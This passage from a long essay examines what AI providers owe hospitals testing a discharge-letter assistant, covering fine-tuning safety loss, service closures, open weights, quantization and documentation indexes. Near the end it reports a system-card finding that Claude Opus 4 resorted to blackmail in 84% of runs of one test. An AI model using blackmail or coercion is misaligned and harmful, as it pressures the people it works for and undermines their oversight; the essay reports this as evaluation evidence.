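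Both studies are about dangerous requests, and a model that refuses all of them can still omit a patient's penicillin allergy. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) is closer to the hospital's problem because it examined how models handle contradictions. A medically tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety-related measure. A discharge assistant often encounters contradictions, such as a penicillin allergy in one note and a prescription for amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, in another. But this result comes from one pair of small models. All these comparisons used models with public weights, so they are weaker evidence about large models tuned through a provider's service, with its filters and checks.

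The size of the effect is also uncertain because safety is hard to measure reliably in tuned models. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found that tuned models sometimes answered safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges scored unreliably. Changing the benchmark or the judge could change the conclusion about whether tuning had done harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) recommends several rounds of training and testing, since one run may not be typical. The tests are still worth running, but a single safety score from a single training run is poor evidence of whether tuning did harm.

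The hospital should keep every patient in the test out of the training examples, or the test will partly measure memory. It also needs to choose carefully among checkpoints. Suppose three checkpoints each omit the allergy in 1% of letters, and testers try each on 100 letters about patients with allergies. Each checkpoint has a 37% chance of a perfect score, and if the results are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the three gets one. The testers would probably choose that checkpoint and believe it was better than the others. The hospital should therefore test the chosen checkpoint again, on a full set of 600 new letters.

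### What the provider would owe

A provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change a model whose safety it has vouched for. *SafeTuneBed* points out that providers do not repeat their expensive safety training after a customer's job, and so implicitly assume that the model's refusals will survive. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) goes further and places the burden of ensuring safety on the provider, because it hosts the tuned model. That is too broad for discharge letters, which the hospital has to check, but about right for the behaviour the provider trained into the model, since only the provider knows how it originally measured that behaviour.

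The hospital therefore has a good claim to run the original safety tests on its tuned model. The provider could let it do so and return the scores without revealing the prompts, which could help someone train a model to pass the tests. OpenAI's 13-category check is already close to this, but a passing result can conceal a large decline. Suppose the threshold in one category is 95% and the original model scored 99.8%. A tuned model that scores 95.5% passes, although its failure rate has risen from 0.2% to 4.5%. The provider should report both models' scores.

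The developer also owes testers the intermediate checkpoints from fine-tuning. With them, testers can see whether a fault appeared late in training and go back to an earlier copy instead of starting again. Only the developer can supply these checkpoints, and a LoRA checkpoint is small enough to store cheaply. The last three checkpoints, which OpenAI provides, are enough for most jobs.

Finally, the provider should explain which safeguards still work after fine-tuning. A filter that runs separately from the model normally will, but the model may stop refusing requests it was trained to refuse. A hospital that relies on the model to refuse requests for another patient's records needs to know which kind of safeguard it has. The provider can write this explanation once, in a paragraph, for all its customers.

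### Who still offers fine-tuning

In early 2024, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) listed OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon among the companies that offered fine-tuning or planned to. OpenAI has since begun to close its service. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never tuned a model, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will not be able to start new fine-tuning jobs.

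Tuned models keep running only until OpenAI retires their base model. OpenAI announced on 14 October that it will shut down GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o, along with every tuned version of them, on 14 January 2027. Its guides list only two other models for fine-tuning, and it had already scheduled both for shutdown in October. A customer who trains a model just before the deadline for training will be able to use it for little more than a week.

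That gave customers three months' notice, when the stated minimum for these models is six months. Customers had known since May that their tuned models would have no successors, but they did not know when the models would stop working. A hospital in this position has to go back to an untuned model, which is a larger change than moving between snapshots. Fitting the 190 hours of a careful retest into three months would take about 15 hours of clinicians' time a week.

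| Company | Newest of its own text models that customers can tune | Who can start a job |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Generally available since 20 November 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova 2 Lite | Customers of its Bedrock service |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024 | Customers of Amazon Bedrock |

Google now has the strongest offer of the four. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list checkpoints and continuous tuning, which lets a customer train an already tuned model further. But the November announcements of its Gemini 4 models do not mention tuning, and Google's customers have also had a gap in tuning access. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a developer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in daily use wrote that Google planned to shut the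 model down in June 2026 and that no newer one could yet be tuned.

Anthropic appears to have no fine-tuning service of its own. Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) that Bedrock was the only managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Claude 3 Haiku is still the only Anthropic model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, so a hospital, for example, cannot fine-tune a current Claude model. Amazon also offers fine-tuning for several Llama models, and reinforcement fine-tuning for Nova 2 Lite and two open models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B.

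Microsoft has sold fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Azure. Microsoft noted in 2025 that the tuned models follow a different retirement schedule from their base models, so OpenAI's dates may not apply to Azure customers. The French company Mistral opened a fine-tuning service for its own models in June 2024. In October 2025, the American start-up Thinking Machines launched a service called Tinker, which trains open models and lets customers download the result.

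### Has better prompting made it unnecessary?

OpenAI says it is closing the service because few customers still need it. In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), the company said that newer models follow instructions much better and that prompting is now "cheaper and faster". Practitioners Sawers cites largely agree. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant, thinks fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money and carries too much risk compared with careful prompts, tools and quality control.

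For discharge letters this is probably right. The London team taught GPT-4 the format with four worked examples in the prompt, and newer models need less help. Training also cannot make a model include an allergy recorded in a nursing note it never received. A required field for allergies would help patients more than 1,000 training examples, and the hospital could test it the same afternoon.

The argument is weaker for small, fast models. OpenAI's own guide still lists advantages of fine-tuning over prompting: it can use more examples than fit in one request, it makes prompts shorter and cheaper, it removes the need to put sensitive examples in every request, and it can train a small model to do one job well. If the hospital put ten full patient records of 100,000 tokens each into every prompt as examples, at $4 per million tokens the records would add $4 to the cost of each letter, or $8,000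 a week before any discount for repeated text. In *Allowlist request*, from June 2026, Dev_Team1 asked Google for tuning because better prompts could no longer improve a live interview product that had to respond quickly.

Neither side has much evidence. AWS News' *Customize Amazon Nova models with Amazon Bedrock fine-tuning* (2026) summarises an Amazon example in which tuning raised the small Nova Micro model's score from 41.4% to about 97%, but it gives no result for a better prompt or a larger model. Amazon sells fine-tuning, OpenAI saves money by closing its service, and Sawers writes for a company that sells tools for the work around models. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) raises a further doubt because large providers increasingly train models to work inside their own software, which may make the models harder to steer in other software.

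A provider may reasonably decide not to sell fine-tuning, and it does not owe access to customers who never had it. If it withdraws the service, it owes customers who built on it at the provider's invitation enough time to test a replacement.

### When the hospital becomes a provider

Fine-tuning a model will almost never make a deployer its provider under EU law. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that, under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change is significant if it used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Even then, recital 109 of the AI Act limits the new provider's duties to the modification.

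If nobody outside the original company knows that figure, the modifier uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The lowest such threshold is 10²³ operations, so the limit is about 3.3 × 10²². Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. If the hospital trained a model of 100 billion parameters three times on 1,000 records of 100,000 tokens each, it would use 6 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10⁸, or 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, which is less than a hundredth of the limit. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly describes modifiers who become providers as exceptional.

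Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model has changed, though. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge have seen institutions alter a model's capabilities quickly with fairly small sets of examples, and the safety studies support this. A hospital could weaken a model's refusals with 100 letters and stay far below the limit. The original provider's documents would then describe a model the hospital no longer uses. In practice, nobody would have to document the new one as a model provider, so the hospital would depend even more on the original provider's before-and-after scores.

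## Access to the weights, and the three kinds compared

A hospital that holds a model's weights can run, test and retrain the model without asking the developer for anything. Meta, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI publish the weights of at least some of their models. "Open-weight" is a more accurate name for these models than the common "open source", because the developers usually don't publish the training data or training code.

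### What the weights let a tester do

The hospital can know exactly which model it tested. Weights are files, so it can hash each file in March and again in June, and if the hashes match, the weights are the same. It should also hash the rest of the serving configuration, including the software that runs the model and the template that arranges the prompt, because an update to either can change a letter even when the weights stay the same.

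The hospital can also repeat a test years later. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 2.0*, the company stopped hosting this 2024 model on 30 March 2025 but still links to its weights. If a letter that the model drafted in 2024 led to a court case in 2028, an investigator could run the same notes through the same model.

She might not get the same letter, even if the hospital had saved the random numbers used in sampling. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same figures in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine is handling at once. Running one request at a time on the same type of machine removes most of this variation. If that type of machine no longer exists, she can run the notes through the model several hundred times and estimate how often it leaves out the allergy.

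Whoever runs the model also controls its sampling, sees its full reasoning and can read log-probabilities for any text, including text the model did not write. Suppose an investigator wants to know how likely the model was to write "severe reaction to penicillin" at one point in a letter. If the phrase has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, she multiplies them and gets 82%. The chance that the letter mentions the allergy at all is usually higher, since the model could use other words or mention it later. If the model reasons before it writes, the figure also depends on the reasoning in that run, so she has to average over several runs.

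Most distinctively, access to the weights lets testers see the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. A tester could record the activations for 500 records that mention an allergy and 500 that don't, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. When a letter omits an allergy, the probe's output can help indicate whether the model represented the allergy internally but left it out, or never represented it when processing the notes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

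A stronger method, activation patching, compares a run in which the model omits the allergy with one in which it includes the allergy after a tester lightly rewords the nursing note. The tester copies activations from the second run into the first, one layer at a time, to see which layer makes the model include the allergy again. This is real evidence about the cause. But the hospital must first find a wording that works, which already gives it a practical repair. It is still unclear how much these methods would add for clinical omissions.

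Finally, patients' records can stay on the hospital's own computers. This is probably the most useful advantage for our hospital, because it can test on real notes without accepting a provider's rules on keeping data. The hospital loses this advantage if it uses an open-weight model through another company's API, because the notes then go to that company.

### What does not come with them

The weights do not show what data the developer trained the model on. For example, the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* finds no information on the data used for pretraining or fine-tuning. This hardly matters for measuring omissions, since the hospital's notes were never public and are unlikely to be in the training data. It matters more to anyone who wants to train the model further. Amazon warns that further training without the original data risks making the model worse at basic tasks,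 though it was promoting a rival service at the time.

Safeguards outside the model do not come with the download either. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers the version Meta hosts, judged that the model would probably have reached the company's "high risk" category for chemistry and biology without safeguards. Meta therefore added several layers of safeguards. When it later released weights, under the name Muse Spark Open, it gave the model extra safety training, because someone who runs the weights can leave out any filter. A hospital that wants a filter has to add one and test it. It also has no provider watching for faults across many customers or answering calls when the assistant stops working at night.

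Running a model also requires hardware with enough memory to hold its weights. The number of bytes needed is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters, so its weights take up 246 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Mistral lists a requirement of 297 gigabytes at 16 bits, presumably to allow for working memory, and 75 gigabytes at four bits.

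Newer models are much larger. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters and advertises that it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would need 1,632 gigabytes, so the model fits on those machines only in a more compact format. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), said it was unclear how easily customers could run Ergo themselves at first, because Amazon had optimised it for its own chips.

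Testing a large model can cost far less than running it all year. Suppose a suitable server rents for $30 an hour. Keeping it on all year would cost about $263,000, while 104,000 letters through an API at 50 cents each would cost $52,000. Renting the server for one day of testing would cost $720. The hospital would also need an engineer who knows how to set the model up, and a small clinic is unlikely to have one.

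### The same weights under different hosts and formats

The same weights can produce different letters on different hosts. Meta lists seven platforms that offer Muse Spark Open through an API, and each may use its own software, settings and hidden instructions. Most of the suspected changes Chauvin and colleagues detected were in models with public weights. Testers who have the weights can at least check a host against their own copy.

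Compression also changes the weights. A 16-bit format has 65,536 possible codes for each weight, while a four-bit format has 16. The software usually divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels chosen for its group. If the levels run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2.

The billions of small rounding errors introduced by compression mostly cancel out, so a compressed model often does about as well as the original on average. But they can change the output when two options are almost equally likely. Suppose that, after the heading "Allergies:", compression lowers the odds of "penicillin" against "none" by a fifth. If the original probability was 99%, it falls only to 98.8%. If it was 52%, it falls to 46%, and at a temperature of zero the model now writes "none". Scores on a benchmark made up mostly of easy cases would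 barely change, but the model could write different letters for the hospital's most confusing records.

Many downloaders use compressed copies, sometimes made by a third party. The start-up instructions in Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* load a four-bit version by default. Mistral itself offers Large 3 in three formats, two of them compressed. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral-Large-3-675B-Instruct-2512*, the eight-bit version needs a server with newer Nvidia chips, while the four-bit version runs on older ones. A hospital's budget may therefore determine which version it uses for its patients.

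The hospital should test the exact copy it will use. If it has already tested a copy in another format, it can run both copies on the same 600 records of patients with allergies, have software search each letter for the allergy, and ask clinicians to read only the cases where the results differ. Developers could also help by stating which format produced their published scores and by publishing scores for every compressed version they distribute, which would only require running tests they already have.

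### How well developers document what they give away

Developers who publish weights usually include a model card, a page that describes the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 models that were most downloaded as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Of the 500, 498 had a card, but only 75.2% had safety-specific fields and only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. Popular models were no better documented than less popular ones. Developers often warned that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they had tested or when the model had failed.

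The true picture is probably worse, because Chae and colleagues looked for safety information by counting keywords. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear risks includes any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card that praised a model's coding capabilities would have counted.

Chae and colleagues propose a standard "safety card" for each model, with sections on which other models influenced it, how the developer trained it to behave, how it responded to attempted misuse, what its known failures are, and what nobody has tested. They make benchmark scores optional because they consider a model's origins more important.

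This is mostly the wrong priority for a hospital, with one exception. If the hospital uses a second model to check letters, it needs to know whether either model learned from the other's outputs, since they might then miss the same allergies. Otherwise, a model's failures matter more to the hospital than which models it was derived from. The template's medical checklist covers whether the model avoids giving diagnoses without disclaimers and refers people to professionals. Those checks suit a chatbot for patients, but a model could pass them all and still leave a penicillin allergy out of a letter. The hospital would get most from the section on known failures, with its instruction to "be specific", and from the list of untested areas.

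Chae and colleagues discuss the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They reply that people who build on models are more technically capable than ordinary consumers. This is truer of a software company than of a clinic, which would find ten plain lines about failures more useful than several pages of tick-boxes.

A second study measured documentation that software can read. An AI bill of materials is a structured file that lists a model's identity, licence, datasets, limitations and other details. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) examined the 97,940 models on Hugging Face, out of 2.9 million, that had more than 100 downloads. An automatic tool generated a file for each model from its public information and scored the file for completeness. The average score was 54.31 out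 of 100.

| Information | Share of files that contained it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

These figures partly reflect how the tool works. Earlier research cited by Chae and colleagues found that intended use is one of the things developers document most, so a share of zero almost certainly means that the tool failed to pick it up. The average score overstates what developers document, because up to 20 of its 100 points come from fields such as a serial number, which the tool can fill in without the developer's help.

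Among models with both a research paper and a declared dataset, 49% of files listed technical limitations, compared with 7% among models with neither. A hospital choosing between two otherwise similar models could reasonably start with the one that has a paper.

Documentation also goes out of date as people copy and alter models. On Hugging Face, arpecious's *Optime 30B* uses the model card for Meta's Muse Glimmer. It may be Meta's model under a new name, but if the weights are different, the card describes another model. A tester can check by comparing hashes, but only if the files are in the same format.

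### What six developers provide

The big developers differ considerably. Amazon (2026) published long tables of benchmark results with Ergo and marked which results came from independent leaderboards. None of the tests is specifically clinical. In *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), The Rundown AI warns of trade-offs in Ergo's licence. The entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba describe these companies' models in general, as Chae and colleagues found them in January.

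| Developer and model | Terms of use | Information for testers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Its own licence, with limited commercial terms | Model card with safety results and a report on evaluation methods; full evaluation report promised for later |
| Amazon, Ergo (December 2026) | Customers may run and adapt it; licence has trade-offs | Benchmarks for coding, science and professional work |
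| Mistral, Large 3 (December 2025) | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence | Model card, several formats and hardware advice; nothing on training data |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss (August 2025) | Apache 2.0 | Model card, also published as a paper |
| DeepSeek, various models | Its own licence with banned uses; different terms for smaller models trained on a larger one's outputs | Ranges from sparse to extensive |
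| Alibaba, Qwen models | Mostly Apache 2.0, plus a separate usage policy | Cards contain relatively few safety terms |

Alibaba's usage policy has a category for high-risk uses, and a hospital would want to know whether discharge letters belong in it. But Chae and colleagues found no reference to the policy in either the model cards or the licence, so a hospital could easily download a Qwen model, read everything supplied with it and never learn that the policy exists. Adding a link to each model card would fix this.

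### What someone who gives a model away still owes

A developer that gives away a model's weights owes testers less than one that sells access through an API, but it should make whatever they need available on the day of release. A company with an API can correct its documentation later and email its customers, while people who have already downloaded the weights may never see a correction.

By that standard, Meta did fairly well with Muse Spark Open, since the model card with detailed safety results was ready at launch. But it should have finished the full evaluation report before the release. A few weeks' delay would have harmed Meta little, and nobody could undo the release if the report contained bad news.

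A large company that publishes weights owes testers its test results, the number format it used to get them, a list of the faults it knew about at release, and public notices of serious faults. It does not owe them technical support, hardware, or filters built for their purpose. This obligation is often only moral, because EU law exempts many openly licensed models from some documentation duties.

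The main objection is that extra duties could discourage companies from publishing weights at all, which would leave testers seriously worse off. But a developer that has already spent heavily on training and testing a model is unlikely to withhold the weights because it has to write down what it found. The objection is stronger for a university group that has run few tests, but such a group can meet its duty by honestly listing what it did not test.

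Anyone who compresses or retrains a model and then redistributes it should also state what they changed and whether they tested the result, because the original developer can't do this for them.

### Between an API and the weights

Some arrangements give testers some of the benefits of having the weights. The simplest is to run an open-weight model on rented computers in the hospital's own cloud account. Meta distributes Muse Spark Open through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds and Hugging Face. The hospital then controls the version and settings without buying a server, and if it already keeps patient records with the same cloud company, it doesn't have to trust anyone new.

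Providers of closed models can sell dedicated capacity, meaning machines that serve one customer. This can keep an old snapshot running for longer, and it stops other customers' requests from affecting the arithmetic. But the hospital still can't hash the weights to check that they are unchanged. Dedicated capacity is reasonable to buy, but providers have no general duty to offer it.

Supervised access goes further. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on a company's premises, or on monitored devices lent by the company. They compare this to the "clean rooms" that companies use before a merger, in which a small team studies confidential information without passing it on to people who could exploit it. A secure enclave, hardware that neither side can look into freely, could protect both parties' secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations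 of this kind, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

Supervised access makes sense after a death, though it would be excessive for routine tests of discharge letters. Suppose a closed model omitted a penicillin allergy from a discharge letter, the patient died, and the hospital has ruled out the notes, the prompt and the filters as causes. An investigator could ask the provider to rerun the case while she watches, with the full reasoning and activations visible. She would leave with only a written finding. Only the provider can arrange this, and it exposes far less than handing over the weights. A provider should agree when the harm is that serious and simpler tests have failed to explain it. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. An investigator who is refused in this way could similarly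 report that she could not rule out a fault in the model.

### Which access answers which question

A provider of a closed model does not owe testers the model's weights. The weights are the provider's most valuable secret, anyone who copied them could remove the safeguards, and testers can answer most of the hospital's questions without them. Testing an open-weight model is no substitute, because its error rate is not reliable evidence about the closed model that writes the letters.

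The hospital could, however, choose an open-weight model for the assistant itself. The loss of quality may be small. In Amazon's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 90.8 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, and several open-weight models scored between 86 and 89. On a set of software tasks, though, Opus scored 85.3 and Ergo only 65.4. Neither test measures how often a model omits allergies, so the hospital would have to compare the models on its own letters. If an open-weight model did as well, privacy and permanence would be good reasons to prefer it, provided the hospital had the staff to run it.

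For testing, the hospital should ask for the least access that answers its question.

| The hospital's question | API access | Fine-tuning access | Weights | Least access that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often do letters omit an allergy? | Answers it, with enough letters | Adds nothing essential | Same test, with more detail from log-probabilities | API |
| Why did this letter omit one? | Can usually separate faults in the notes, prompt and filters | Adds little | Can also show where the model lost the information | API for a practical repair; weights or supervised access for a cause inside the model |
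| Can we repeat the test? | While the snapshot lasts, trusting the provider | Until the provider retires the tuned model | For years, if the hospital also saves the software and settings | API for months; weights for years |
| Can patients' records stay in the hospital? | No | No, and the training examples leave too | Yes, on the hospital's own machines | Weights |
| How does the model behave after adaptation? | Only if someone has already tuned it | Yes, using the provider's methods | Yes, using any method | API to test an existing tuned model; fine-tuning access to create one |

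## Documentation for people testing an application

Whatever access the hospital has, its clinicians can check only some of the letters. By the time a model goes on sale, its provider has run it on many tasks and knows something about where it fails. If the provider clearly documents these failures, the clinicians can start with the letters most likely to contain errors.

### Cards and guides

A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, what the model is for and what its limitations are. A system card is a longer report that a provider publishes with a new model. It covers the model's abilities and risks, and often the safeguards around it. A usage guide explains to application developers how to write prompts, choose settings and add safeguards of their own.

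Much of this material is for the public, not for testers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports IBM's estimate that one of its Granite 3 models cost $10 million to build. Economists can use that figure, but it would not change how the hospital tests its letters. The hospital would change its plans the same day if a developer warned it that a model loses details in records longer than 80,000 tokens, though that warning would interest few members of the public.

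### Would it change the tests?

That difference suggests that a document is useful to application evaluators if reading it would change which tests they run. They might add a test, drop one, or spend more time on one kind of patient.

Suppose the hospital plans to check 600 letters about patients with allergies, and one record in ten is longer than 80,000 tokens. A random sample would include about 60 letters based on long records. If none of them omitted an allergy, the failure rate for long records could still be as high as 5%. After reading the warning, the hospital could instead check 300 letters based on long records and 300 based on shorter ones, which would take the same 100 hours. If it found no omissions, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to 1% for long records and rise from about 0.6% to 1% for shorter ones. The higher limit for shorter records is worth accepting if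 the warning is right.

Reassuring statements deserve more caution. If a provider reports that its model finds 99% of the facts hidden in long documents, the hospital still has to test long records, because the provider did not test the model on nursing notes full of abbreviations. The hospital should drop a test only if the provider has run nearly the same test on nearly the same material.

The criterion helps to decide what a provider owes to testers in particular. It leaves out other good reasons for documentation. Buyers use documentation to choose between models, and courts may use it to work out who was at fault. The table applies the criterion to the hospital's assistant, using invented statements.

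| Field | A statement that would change the tests | What the hospital would do |
|---|---|---|
| Training cut-off | The training data ends in January 2026 | Add records that mention drugs launched since then, including any related to penicillin |
| Languages | Separate results for each language | Add notes with passages in the weakest languages its patients speak |
| Known failures | The model tends to drop details from the middle of long inputs | Put the same allergy at the start, middle and end of long records |
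| Intended uses | The provider has not tested summaries of clinical records | Give no weight to the provider's scores when deciding how many letters to check |
| Default prompts and filters | A filter stops some descriptions of self-harm | Add records of overdoses |
| Recommended safeguards | Developers should ask for the source of each claim | Compare letters written with and without this instruction |
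| Models it derives from | The developer trained it on another model's outputs | Avoid using that other model to check the letters |

Documentation of known failures helps most, because the hospital might otherwise need thousands of letters to discover them. Results by language save time, but the hospital can test its patients' languages itself if it has to. A statement of intended uses usually helps least, because a description such as "general-purpose assistant" fits almost anything. Recommended safeguards can also reveal failures. If a usage guide advises developers to ask the model for sources, the model has probably made claims without any.

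### Three statements about Claude

In the summary published with the system card for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) describes the model as a cheaper complement to Opus 5.5 and "strongest at well-scoped everyday tasks". Writing a letter about one night in hospital with a broken wrist is a well-scoped task, but writing one about a three-week stay with contradictory notes may not be. The hospital could therefore sort its test records into simple and complicated ones and run both groups through both models. If Sonnet matched Opus only on the simple records, the hospital could send the complicated ones to Opus. Anthropic could have made its description much more useful by adding which tasks Sonnet does worse than Opus, and by how much.

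The same summary lists "creating polished documents" among Sonnet's strengths, but this doesn't help the hospital decide what to test. The hospital was already going to read the letters, and a polished letter can still omit a penicillin allergy.

Some findings are useful because testers can reuse the method. The *Anthropic Transparency Report*, compiled by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, reproduces many statements from the 2025 system card for Claude 4. In one test, Anthropic gave several versions of Claude a mix of positive and negative articles to summarise, and found that the summaries mentioned both kinds equally often. The hospital could copy this design by writing records that each contain two drug reactions, one noted by a doctor and one by a nurse, and counting how often the letters mention each.

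The same system card records that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of one test. This result matters to anyone who lets a model send emails unsupervised. It would not change the tests for an assistant that can only give a doctor a draft letter, but it should change them if the hospital gave the assistant an email account.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan and colleagues' index is the broadest measure of what providers disclose. Its third edition came out in December 2025, and there does not appear to be a 2026 edition yet.

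The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern what happens afterwards, from usage policies to safe-harbour promises for outside researchers. The index's researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13, each on one flagship model. Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, the researchers collected public information, and an AI agent searched in parallel.

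Two researchers scored each answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. The best-known companies came in the middle: Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26. Mistral scored 18, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. No company got a point for disclosing how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

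The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. The drop is weaker evidence than it appears that the industry became far more secretive in a year, because both the criteria and the companies changed. Stanford University (2025) cautioned that the criteria had changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new and only nine were unchanged, and the researchers had made several of the others stricter. Nine companies appear in both editions, and their scores fell by an average of only five or six points. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

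Companies were also less willing to take part in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Of those contacted, 30% agreed to write a report, compared with 74% the year before. This affects the scores, because a company can reveal facts in its own report that an outsider could never find. Reports that companies wrote themselves scored about twice as high as the others, so a low score may partly reflect a company's refusal to write one.

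Some companies clearly disclosed less, and one case matters to testers. In 2024, Amazon said it would notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025, it disclosed no such protocol for its newer Nova models, although its Bedrock service labeled each model with its life-cycle stage.

### The indicators a tester needs

Seven of the indicators are directly relevant to the hospital's test plan. For each indicator, the table leaves out companies whose results are unclear from Wan and colleagues' paper.

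| What the indicator asks | Companies that got the point | Companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| How does the company label, update and retire versions? | Alibaba, Anthropic, IBM, OpenAI | Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |
| Is there a change log? | All 13 | None |
| In what number format do customers get the model (quantization)? | IBM | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Does the company offer or recommend safeguards for outside developers? | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer | DeepSeek |
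| Is there documentation for responsible use? | AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| Is the default system prompt public for at least one channel? | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM | Mistral, OpenAI |
| Which models does this one derive from? | AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta, Writer | Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |

Anthropic got six of these seven points and OpenAI four, so both did better on what testers need than they did overall, where they scored 46 and 35. A hospital that chose a provider by total score would give a lot of weight to facts about energy, water and staffing that are irrelevant to the hospital's letters.

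But a point shows only that a company disclosed something. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* sets out the rule for responsible-use documentation, under which a company gets the point if it either provides the documentation or states that it provides none. The rule for developer safeguards works the same way. This makes sense in an index of transparency, since an honest "no" is informative, but a company can get the documentation point without giving a hospital any guide to use.

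The system prompt indicator has a similar weakness. A company can meet it by disclosing the prompt for one channel, such as its consumer chatbot, even if the hospital uses the API. A change log can also earn the point by listing new features without ever mentioning a change to a filter. The researchers also did not test whether the disclosures were true. For example, they checked what OpenAI had published about its version policy but did not monitor whether its snapshots stayed the same.

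A developer can help testers just by saying whether it has quantized, or compressed, a model. When OpenAI cut the price of o3 in June 2025, customers had reason to wonder whether it had quantized the model to save money. The programmer Willison (2025) quoted a reply from Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI: "Not quantized. Weights are the same." A hospital that believed him could skip a full retest. But this was an informal remark that many customers would never have seen, and the index gave OpenAI no point for quantization. OpenAI did describe the quantization of gpt-oss, whose weights are public, in its official documentation. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.83 billion parameters in a file of about 65 gigabytes, or roughly 4.5 bits per parameter.

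### Where a model comes from

Developers often use older models to help build new ones, for example to write training examples, filter data or grade answers, and a new model can inherit the older one's faults. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each developer document these links as a graph. Each node is a model, dataset, benchmark, website or AI service, and each arrow shows that one influenced the creation of another. The paper distinguishes 13 kinds of link, including training on another model's outputs, adapting its weights and using it as a judge.

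The researchers drew such maps by hand for 15 families of models, using technical reports from 2023 to 2025. They recorded 1,161 separate items and 2,778 links, some of them nine steps away from the final model. A second researcher relabelled a sample of 285 links and almost always chose the same category. The map for OLMo 3, a model whose developer publishes its training data, has 681 items, while the map for Claude 4 has 56. This difference probably reflects what the two developers disclosed more than how they built their models. In every map but one, some links led back to an unnamed source.

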